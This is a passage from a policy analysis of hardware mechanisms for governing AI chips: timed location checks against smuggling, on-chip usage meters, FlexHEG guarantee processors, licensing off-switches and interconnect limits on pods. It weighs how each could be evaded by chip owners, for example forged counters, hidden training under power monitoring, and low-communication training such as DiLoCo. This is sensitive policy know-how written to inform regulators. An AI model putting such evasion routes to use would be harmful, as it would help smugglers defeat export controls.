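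A limit of 1,500 kilometers is useful when the server is farther than that from any territory it needs to rule out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, or even 13, can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. That makes it fairly easy to check chips in Malaysia's data-center region of Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. Checking chips in Hanoi is harder because the city is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, and a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out.

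A fast reply is evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply says little about its location because a congested network or a busy server could have caused the delay. If a chip in Johor took 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Singapore, the verifier could conclude only that the chip was within about 6,000 kilometers, a range that includes nearly all of China. Since congestion can only add delay, the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. It can also use several landmarks. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

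The time a chip takes to sign its response also loosens the distance limit. Every millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometers at light speed, so a chip that needed 20 milliseconds would add 3,000 kilometers and make the check useless in most of Asia. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it was certain that the owner couldn't make the chip sign faster. In a better design, the chip answers the timed challenge with something very quick to compute, then signs a message that links that answer to its identity. Existing firmware may not support this, which is one reason that location verification takes more work than timing today's attestation.

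IAPS expects timing methods to be accurate to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometers. Voltgrid News cites a best-case figure from CSET of about 20 miles (32 kilometers), which corresponds to a round trip of about 0.2 milliseconds at light speed. A method with that accuracy can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. But to catch smuggling, officials mostly need to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and IAPS considers this narrower check close to ready for use. It sees several unsolved problems with finding a chip anywhere in the world without knowing where to start.

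Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly confirm one another's presence. These checks would show that the group was still together but not where it was, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice. This would help most in large data centers and add little for a university with four GPUs in one server.

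### Tests and costs

The demonstration with H100s used landmark servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial cloud service, according to Transformer. This suggests that a regulator could rent much of the network instead of building it. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that the necessary key is already in the processors, according to Nvidia's documentation. IAPS thought a rollout could take as little as six months.

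Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to the company. It uses server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026) and is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

These cases show that the method works with cooperative owners, but not how often it would catch uncooperative ones. The customers who have installed Fleet Intelligence so far presumably have nothing to hide. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States will be a better test, though Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to an operator that declines.

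IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is hard to reconcile with another estimate that Transformer attributes to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone. Transformer gives the lower figure as the cost of the firmware update, which may explain part of the gap, but IAPS describes it as the cost of setting up and maintaining the whole system. The lower figure may also assume a small network that only has to show that chips are not in restricted countries.

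Even the highest of these figures is small for the industry. At $12.5 million a year, the annual cost would be $125 per chip across the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers today, or $12.50 across a million chips, and the chips themselves cost tens of thousands of dollars each. But neither estimate seems to include the staff who would follow up when a chip failed to respond, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

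### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) is the most careful recent assessment of ways to locate chips. It judges each method by whether officials could verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily they could repeat it. Timed replies did better than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections where the owner mails in a chip. The paper's preferred system combines timed replies with physical inspections to investigate leads. Timed replies are cheaper than inspections and scale better.

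CSET concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". This is less favorable than IAPS's "relatively cheap", and probably fairer, because CSET's system includes inspections. CSET also expects modest benefits. Location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but its "significant shortcomings" limit its net value, and CSET thinks these have received too little attention.

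Some of those limits follow from the method. Verifying a chip's location doesn't identify its user, so a chip in its approved location in Malaysia may be working for a Chinese company that rents it remotely. The BIS rule on remote access addresses that problem in a different way. Tech Times, as summarized by Voltgrid News, adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A chip also can't answer a challenge while it is boxed, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit.

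A regulator could partly make up for that by setting a deadline for chips to check in. If 5,000 chips left for a buyer in Johor in March and none had checked in by June, an official could call the buyer, and then visit. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline because of construction delays. Others deliberately keep their data centers off the internet, and for those the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits instead.

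CSET also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants the landmark and reporting servers to belong to a third party certified by BIS. Fleet Intelligence doesn't fit this model well, because Nvidia provides the tool, its customers use it to prove their own compliance, and both profit from the sales in question.

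CSET would let companies first choose their own form of location verification, so that industry could test several. After a trial period, BIS could mandate the best one or keep the flexible approach. A graduated requirement that specified the exact technical form of location verification for top-tier chips would skip this trial.

### "Potentially infeasible"

Industry groups have been much less optimistic than the think tanks. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, TechNet and others wrote a letter calling the act's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 SIA opposed the bill again and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

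That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act. According to Newsroom America, Foster summed up the reaction of Nvidia's representatives during technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." He also said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation isn't strong evidence by itself. But he is a former particle physicist who designed several computer chips, and when he told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia has since provided stronger evidence for his account by making location verification a condition for a whole class of overseas customers. It can't easily require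 verification and still maintain that it is infeasible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of the change as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

SIA called the method "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible". The basic method is not new, although its use on other people's AI chips is. "Untested" was an exaggeration in March, given the H100 demonstration, but nobody seems to have published a test against determined smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is hard to defend for recent Nvidia chips. However, SIA represents many companies, and any whose chips lack a usable attestation key would need new silicon, which typically takes two or three years.

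"Infeasible" could also mean that the system wouldn't stop smuggling, and the industry has a stronger case for that claim. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that on December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling but added that no company could stop it alone, which is close to CSET's view.

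### What exempting mid-tier chips saves

If location verification mostly requires firmware and servers, a chip that can already attest has most of what it needs. The table lists the main costs, with a rough analysis of which ones a regulator would avoid by exempting mid-tier chips. The analysis is for the two-tier model and does not come from any published estimate.

| Cost | What the exemption saves |
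|---|---|
| Secret key, secure boot and signatures | Nothing, because mid-tier chips need them anyway |
| Landmark servers | Little, because top-tier chips need the network anyway |
| Firmware for timed replies | One round of development and testing for each mid-tier product line |
| Records of where each chip should be | Upkeep for every mid-tier chip, including after resale |
| Following up on slow or missing replies | Staff time and inspections, probably the largest saving |

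The hardware saving is close to zero. The firmware saving is small for a designer like Nvidia, which could reuse most of the code across chips from one generation. It would be larger for a company with one mid-tier product and no top-tier ones.

The amounts in the last two rows grow with the number of owners. Top-tier chips are mostly in large data centers with professional staff, where one phone call can settle a question about 10,000 chips. Mid-tier chips are more likely to be in hospitals, universities and small companies. As an invented example, if there were 2 million mid-tier chips at 20,000 sites, and 5 percent of the sites each year had an alarm that only a visit could settle, 1,000 visits at $5,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about as much as 200 landmark servers. Alarms would have to be rare for this cost to be trivial.

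So the exemption mostly saves paperwork, visits and the burden on owners of keeping a chip in contact with an outside server, and saves very little engineering. This matters because engineering decisions last for the life of the chip, whereas a regulator can impose or lift a reporting duty at any time.

Attestation and location verification are also less separate than the two-tier table suggests. If a mid-tier chip sends its attestation to a server abroad, the server can time the reply and get a rough upper limit on the chip's distance. That limit might be thousands of kilometers, because the reply time includes the time the chip takes to sign. To keep mid-tier chips free of location checks, the rules would have to let owners verify the chips with no outside contact. But then the regulator would see an attestation only during an inspection or after a seizure.

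It seems better to require every attesting chip to support timed replies, and to vary how often it must give them by performance tier. Top-tier chips might answer every week. Mid-tier chips might answer once after installation, and after that only if an official had a reason to ask. A regulator could require mid-tier chips to answer more often in places with a high risk of diversion, much as the Chip Security Act would allow mechanisms to vary by region and party. If smugglers moved to mid-tier chips, officials could tighten the schedule without waiting years for new chips.

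Unused firmware tends to have undiscovered bugs, and a chip that has been offline since 2027 won't have the 2029 security fix when an official asks it to reply. Some mid-tier chips also go into equipment with no reliable network connection. Exempting these chips from timed replies makes sense because of where they are used, not because of their TPP. According to Semiconductor Engineering, no single approach works best everywhere, since the precision a check needs and the power and money it can use vary between types of chip.

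## Usage metering on top-tier chips

A usage meter counts some part of a chip's work, and the chip signs the count with the same key it uses for attestation. The count would help show whether the chip has spent the past three months training a large model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle, which location verification can't show.

Governments currently rely on developers to report how much compute they use for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

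### From a count to a training run

O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, including uses of its floating-point and integer arithmetic units, data sent to memory or to other chips, energy, and clock cycles. Arithmetic is closest to what the legal thresholds measure, but the meter has to cover every number format, because one that counted only floating-point operations would miss work done in 8-bit integers.

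Clock cycles are a simpler measure, and every AI chip can count them, but they accumulate even when the chip is doing little, so they give only an upper limit on the operations performed. An H100 can perform at most about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, or 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> over 30 days. If it averaged 40 percent of its rated peak, the actual total would be 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

To turn counts into evidence about a training run, a regulator would need something like this:

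1. The developer declares the run and lists the chips it will use.
2. The regulator sends each chip a fresh challenge, and the chip signs its current reading.
3. When training ends, each chip signs a new reading.
4. The regulator subtracts the old readings from the new ones, adds up the differences, and compares the sum with the legal threshold or the developer's own figure.

An auditor or a cloud provider could do the regulator's part. As with attestation, the owner could withhold a reading but couldn't alter it.

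Each usage meter measures one chip's work, so estimating a training run's compute means adding up the readings from many chips. Even with perfect meters, the total will be too high if the same chips also served customers, and too low if the developer left some chips off the list. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers could report selectively unless outsiders know which chips belong to the cluster.

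### Existing counters and signed firmware

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips, according to a study by the research organization RAND that Ansari cites. In the cheapest meter, firmware would read these counters at regular intervals and add the results to a running total, stored in memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't rewrite. The chip would include this total in its signed attestation.

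The signature would prove that approved firmware on a particular chip reported the number, but not that the number was right, because someone could have tampered with the counter before the firmware read it. Nvidia built these counters for debugging, where the user has no reason to cheat. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with privileged control of the host server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that the H100 has no built-in sealed log. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read such counters or attested firmware to monitor them.

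Ansari considers this the weakest of the metering designs against a determined cheat, but suitable in the near term for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers. That seems right, because a large American cloud company has a lot to lose from rigging its counters, and an auditor could compare the counters with the company's billing records.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. In the strongest form of the design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of its secret keys, and the design could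 also permanently disable the AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how these processors could count operations across a whole cluster:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and sets the count to zero.
2. As the AI chip works, the guarantee processor keeps a count of its operations.
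3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed to that data, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges the log with its own. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate with the combined log goes with it.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips together had performed only 3,000. The full log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

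A developer could also try to hide some of a model's training operations by training it halfway, copying it out of the cluster and bringing it back disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the rules could require a long delay before outside data can be used. If each run had to stop at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the delay was three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting from saved copies.

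Step 2 is the weak point because the guarantee processor sits outside the arithmetic units and has to get its local count from the chip's own performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or its power use. The processor could catch some false counts by recomputing random samples of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this.

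Ansari writes that nobody has yet worked out how much routing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne have roughly estimated one part of this overhead, the encryption. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

Replacing a server's network card with a FlexHEG version would be quicker than redesigning the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. But chips that exchange data directly over NVLink bypass the network card, so a FlexHEG processor on the card would miss much of the traffic.

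### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits across the chip itself. Each one, called a security block, controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right. It works only while it has some usage allowance left:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number.
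2. The chip collects these numbers, and its owner sends them to whoever authorizes use, perhaps a regulator.
3. The regulator signs a license for each random number and sends the licenses back.
4. Each block checks its license with a public key built into its circuitry, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for every operation it authorizes. At zero, it shuts off the logic it controls.

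The random numbers stop an owner from reusing an old license. The blocks need only the public key, so they hold no secret for a thief to extract.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add protection against voltage attacks and information leaks through power use. But even if the blocks were three times as large, they would use only 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

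Having so many blocks forces an attacker to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them, and then to do the same on the next chip. It also requires many licenses. Petrie assumes two per block per day, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can sign that many, but an outage lasting several days could stop every chip.

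The blocks are crude meters. They don't report a running total, so the regulator knows only how much use it has licensed. Actual use may be much lower, because any unused allowance is lost when the chip loses power.

### Counting and permission

The security blocks are a form of offline licensing, which the two-tier model leaves out. Petrie (2024) had already designed a simpler, firmware-only version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Its license is a small signed file with a chip's ID, a license number and a quantity of clock cycles. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the ID is its own and that the license number is higher than any it has used, then counts down the cycles. When they run out, the chip stops until it gets another license.

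Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough for an H100 to run for about six days. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner could request licenses by email and load them by hand. Owners might stockpile licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets more. Ansari describes a variant from RAND in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping.

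A passive meter records a chip's usage but doesn't stop the chip from running. If the owner stops sending readings, the regulator can investigate or impose a fine, but a smuggled chip keeps working. Under offline licensing, a smuggled chip stops when its licenses run out, even if nobody knows where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a pause button that would let a national regulator or treaty body halt large-scale AI development by declining to renew chips' quotas.

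The same power makes licensing much harder to accept, because any country that imported the chips would depend on whoever held the signing keys. Ansari expects many governments to object. The Chip Security Act would also be a poor basis for licensing, since the June amendment does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality. A passive count is more proportionate for a graduated requirement that only has to inform a regulator.

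### How ready the designs are

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, rates 20 hardware-related governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. These ratings bear most directly on metering:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Software location checks using timed replies | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
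| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |

"Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these mechanisms, and that the new chips would take 4 more years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. A regulator could require location verification on top-tier chips years before it could require a secure meter.

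Most newer experiments have tried to measure chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor coil around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The system learned the current pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current no longer matched it. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

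The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs running continuously would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method depends on honest reference recordings. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training. The monitor is a working prototype, but it checks whether a chip is doing the declared kind of work and does not count the operations the chip has performed.

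Monfared and colleagues tried sending GPUs computing puzzles and timing the answers, because a chip busy with other work takes longer to solve them. They present the results only as rough indicators of use. The puzzles also consume power and computing time.

### When only some of the chips have meters

Suppose the rules require meters on H100s but not on H20s, and a developer trains one model on both for 30 days. The figures below assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of rated peak.

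| Chips | Metered? | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100s | Yes | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 32,000 H20s | No | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Whole run | | 13.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The meters show 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but they missed 37 percent of the work, and the model is actually above the threshold. Meter readings can establish a minimum for the computation in a run if the regulator knows that the H100s did nothing else, but they can't show that the run stayed below a limit unless other evidence rules out a contribution from unmetered chips.

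Simple counters wouldn't reveal a problem here, but FlexHEG would. Data from the H20s would reach the H100s without a log attached, so the guarantee processors would record its source as unknown. The regulator would then know that the total was incomplete, but not how many operations had produced the data.

One remedy is to make the developer declare all the chips in the cluster, including those without meters. The H20s would still have device identities, so an inspector could check the list against the chips. But the list would give only a loose upper limit on the computation performed. At their full rated speed, 32,000 H20s could perform 12.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, so the regulator would know only that the total was between 8.2 and 20.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

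Scher and Thiergart describe a way to narrow the range. The developer keeps a record of what each chip was doing and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, the H20s were available for 23 million chip-hours, and at full speed they would need about 3.4 million to push the run over the threshold. The developer would have to account for the other 19.6 million or so. An inspector could rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that they were real, but rival countries would need a data center that both trusted.

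Cloud providers' billing records already contain much of the usage data for rented chips. IAPS suggests auditing the computing capacity that providers supply to each customer, and expects this to have medium effectiveness. Billing records don't depend on a chip's tier, so they could cover both H100s and H20s, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns.

Power meters could also cover every chip in a building, but they provide weak evidence. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much computation an operator could hide on A100s without the total energy use looking suspicious. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. When they let the verifier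 rerun the declared work and added other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9 percent.

If those results carried over to H20s, 41 percent of the H20s' capacity would be about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far more than the 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> needed to cross the threshold. At 5.9 percent, the total would be only 0.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the regulator could rule out a violation. But this assumes that the declared work actually ran, which the regulator can't confirm with a power meter.

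*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data center. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would give the auditor a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The system would make it hard to get the results of an undeclared run out of the data center, but it wouldn't count operations. The device is still only a design, and the proposal doesn't cover undeclared hardware.

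It might be simpler to have mid-tier chips include a count of clock cycles in their attestations. The count would overstate their work, and on current chips the owner could probably tamper with it. But it would at least distinguish chips that had run all month from those that had been off, without the expense of a guarantee processor.

### What a reading gives away

Developers often treat the size of a training run as a trade secret, and detailed readings could reveal more than its size. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. A meter that reported memory and network traffic every second could expose similar information. O'Gara and colleagues worry that governments with too much access to chip activity could use it for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work.

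Much of this objection is about how often the meter reports and in how much detail. One total at the end of a run reveals little about the model's design, and a developer above a reporting threshold would have to disclose the total anyway. The objection is stronger for developers below the threshold, who would have to disclose a figure the law doesn't otherwise require.

Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors combine their counts and certify only that a model took less than some number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure. The hardware and software would be open source so that owners could look for back doors. This is a good solution, but it depends on one of the least mature designs. Until that design is ready, an independent auditor could add up ordinary counter readings and tell the regulator only whether the total was above the limit. Companies already trust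 auditors with secrets of this kind, but the United States and China would have much more trouble agreeing on an auditor.

Leaving mid-tier chips unmetered doesn't necessarily protect confidentiality, either. In the mixed cluster above, the developer would have to account for millions of chip-hours with job records and let someone rerun part of the work. This would reveal far more than a signed total from each H20. A developer could avoid most of this disclosure by keeping unmetered chips out of its large training runs, or by volunteering to meter them.

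## Interconnect restrictions on top-tier chips

A regulator who can't measure all the computation used in a training run might instead limit how many chips can work on it together. An interconnect restriction lets chips within a group, called a pod, exchange data at full speed but slows data that crosses the pod's boundary. A laboratory with one pod could still train small models and run larger ones, but a company with a thousand pods would struggle to use them as one machine.

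That was the theory in 2023, but researchers have since trained a fairly large model over ordinary internet connections, so some interconnect limits that once looked strict may now have little effect.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually split a large model across a group of chips and run many such groups in parallel, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. At every step, each group computes a small correction, called a gradient, for each of the model's weights. The groups average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical.

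The amount of data that groups of chips must exchange during training depends on the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart calculate this for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient, each group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes each way at every training step. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group needed roughly 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

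Inference needs far less bandwidth, because only the users' text and the model's answers must enter or leave the group. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same 128 chips would take in about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less data than the gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured a similar gap on two servers with two A100s each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Four chips are a tiny cluster, but the gap is large enough that it would probably persist in a more realistic test of ordinary training.

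### The 2023 request for comment

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in the numbers needed to train large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such a safeguard could then be exempt from the controls. The request was part of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that created the two classes of controlled chip.

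In the request's example, a manufacturer might sell a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their other processors and network cards, that could not communicate with anything outside the set at more than 1 gigabyte per second "in at least one of the input or output direction". Each device might prove its identity to the others by signing with a key in tamperproof hardware. BIS also asked what such products would cost, how soon they could reach the market and whether anyone would buy them.

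This offered lighter controls in exchange for a limit, rather than adding the limit to the other requirements for top-tier chips.

CNAS (2024) estimated that training a cutting-edge general-purpose model cost-effectively takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. A set of 256 is well short of that, though it might be enough for a specialized model. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) suggested a more flexible approach, in which hardware would need remote approval if it were part of a cluster above a certain size or link speed.

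### Fixed Set

Researchers at RAND answered the request in 2024 with a design they called Fixed Set. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Gabriel Kulp of the RAND team, describe how it could work:

1. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorizes each one to connect only to the other members.
2. Security hardware on the chips protects the membership list and the keys that prove who is on it.
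3. Members exchange data with one another at full speed. Everything else has to use a slow connection.
4. The chips test for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

Checking pod membership only at power-on would not be enough, because an owner could move a cable afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data leaving a chip, so that only chips with the right keys can read it. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic over PCIe, but NVLink would probably need its own. Nvidia has a commercial reason to add them, since some customers want to keep their data secret while it moves between GPUs. Chips could instead challenge each other to prove their identities at random times, but this would be less secure.

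Restricting a pod to a fixed list of chips makes repairs difficult. If, for illustration, 2 percent of chips failed permanently each year, a pod of 64 would lose one or two a year and a pod of 256 about five, so a pod that could never add chips would slowly shrink. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can update the list securely. Pods could include spare chips from the start, or the manufacturer could sign a new list that adds the replacement and removes the failed chip. Without the removal, an owner could make the pod bigger by reporting working chips as broken.

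Resale is simple if the whole pod is sold together. Someone who bought only eight chips from a pod of 64 could still link those eight, since they are on the same list, but could never link them to chips from outside the pod. This would hurt the second-hand market and smugglers who collect chips from many sellers, but not smugglers who obtain a complete pod.

O'Gara and colleagues' alternative is an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect, which makes repair and resale easier. Chips would check the cap periodically and cut their connections if the authority had lowered it. But a forged instruction could raise the cap, and foreign buyers would depend on whoever issued the genuine instructions, much as they would under offline licensing.

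In both designs, an attacker who compromised only a few chips could use them to pass averaged gradients from one pod to another. Data could also leave through the PCIe connection and the host server, so the limit has to cover every route out of the pod, not just NVLink.

### How long an exchange takes

For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of updates is 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A pod of 64 chips, each able to send 1 gigabyte per second, would take about 31 seconds to send its updates and another 31 to receive the combined updates, for a total of about 62 seconds.

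However, BIS's example limited the whole set of chips, rather than each chip, to 1 gigabyte per second. A pod under that limit would need 2,000 seconds in each direction, or more than an hour in total. The table assumes that each training step takes 10 seconds and that the chips sit idle during the exchange.

| Limit on outside links | Two-way exchange | Training time if pods exchange at every step | Training time if pods exchange every 100 steps |
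|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s per chip | 62 seconds | About 7 times as long | 6% longer |
| 1 GB/s for the whole pod | 4,000 seconds | About 400 times as long | 5 times as long |
| 1 GB/s for the whole pod, with updates compressed 100-fold | 40 seconds | 5 times as long | 4% longer |

The per-chip limit severely restricts training if the pods exchange updates after every step, but has little effect if they exchange them every 100 steps. It might not restrict smaller models at all. A group of 128 chips would have a combined 128 gigabytes per second, almost exactly what Llama's ordinary training needed, so a rule would have to state clearly that the limit applies to the pod as a whole.

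These delays are also upper estimates. Most network links can send and receive at the same time, which would halve the delays, and a developer could hide most of the remaining time by keeping the chips computing during the exchange.

The size of the pod also limits the memory available for training. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need around 16 terabytes, or 250 gigabytes on each of 64 chips, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A developer could move some of this data to the host servers or split the model between pods, but either would slow training.

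### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with NVLink cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. V3 has 671 billion parameters and was among the strongest openly available models at the time. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out to 57 days on the full cluster.

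The slower links didn't stop DeepSeek from building V3, but its engineers had to design around them. V3 uses only a small part of its neural network for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the engineers limited each token to at most four servers. They also overlapped communication with computing and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which left fewer for computing.

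V3 is good evidence that halving a chip's link speed doesn't work as a restriction, but it is little evidence about cutting that speed a thousandfold. It therefore doesn't prove that link limits in general don't work, as people sometimes claim. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server. Each H800 could still send about 50 gigabytes per second to the rest of the cluster, so 64 of them had 3,200 times as much outside bandwidth as the 2023 example would have allowed.

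### Training with few exchanges

The stronger evidence against link limits comes from methods that let groups of chips train alone for long periods. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the basic procedure:

1. Every group starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
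2. Each group trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100 or 500.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The groups average these changes and use the result to update the shared model. The update also takes account of earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.
5. All the groups continue from the updated model.

Exchanging every 100 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 100, but each exchange is as large as before. A later version spreads out each exchange by sending one fragment of the model at a time while training continues. This matters for a speed limit because the method then needs a lower peak speed as well as less total traffic.

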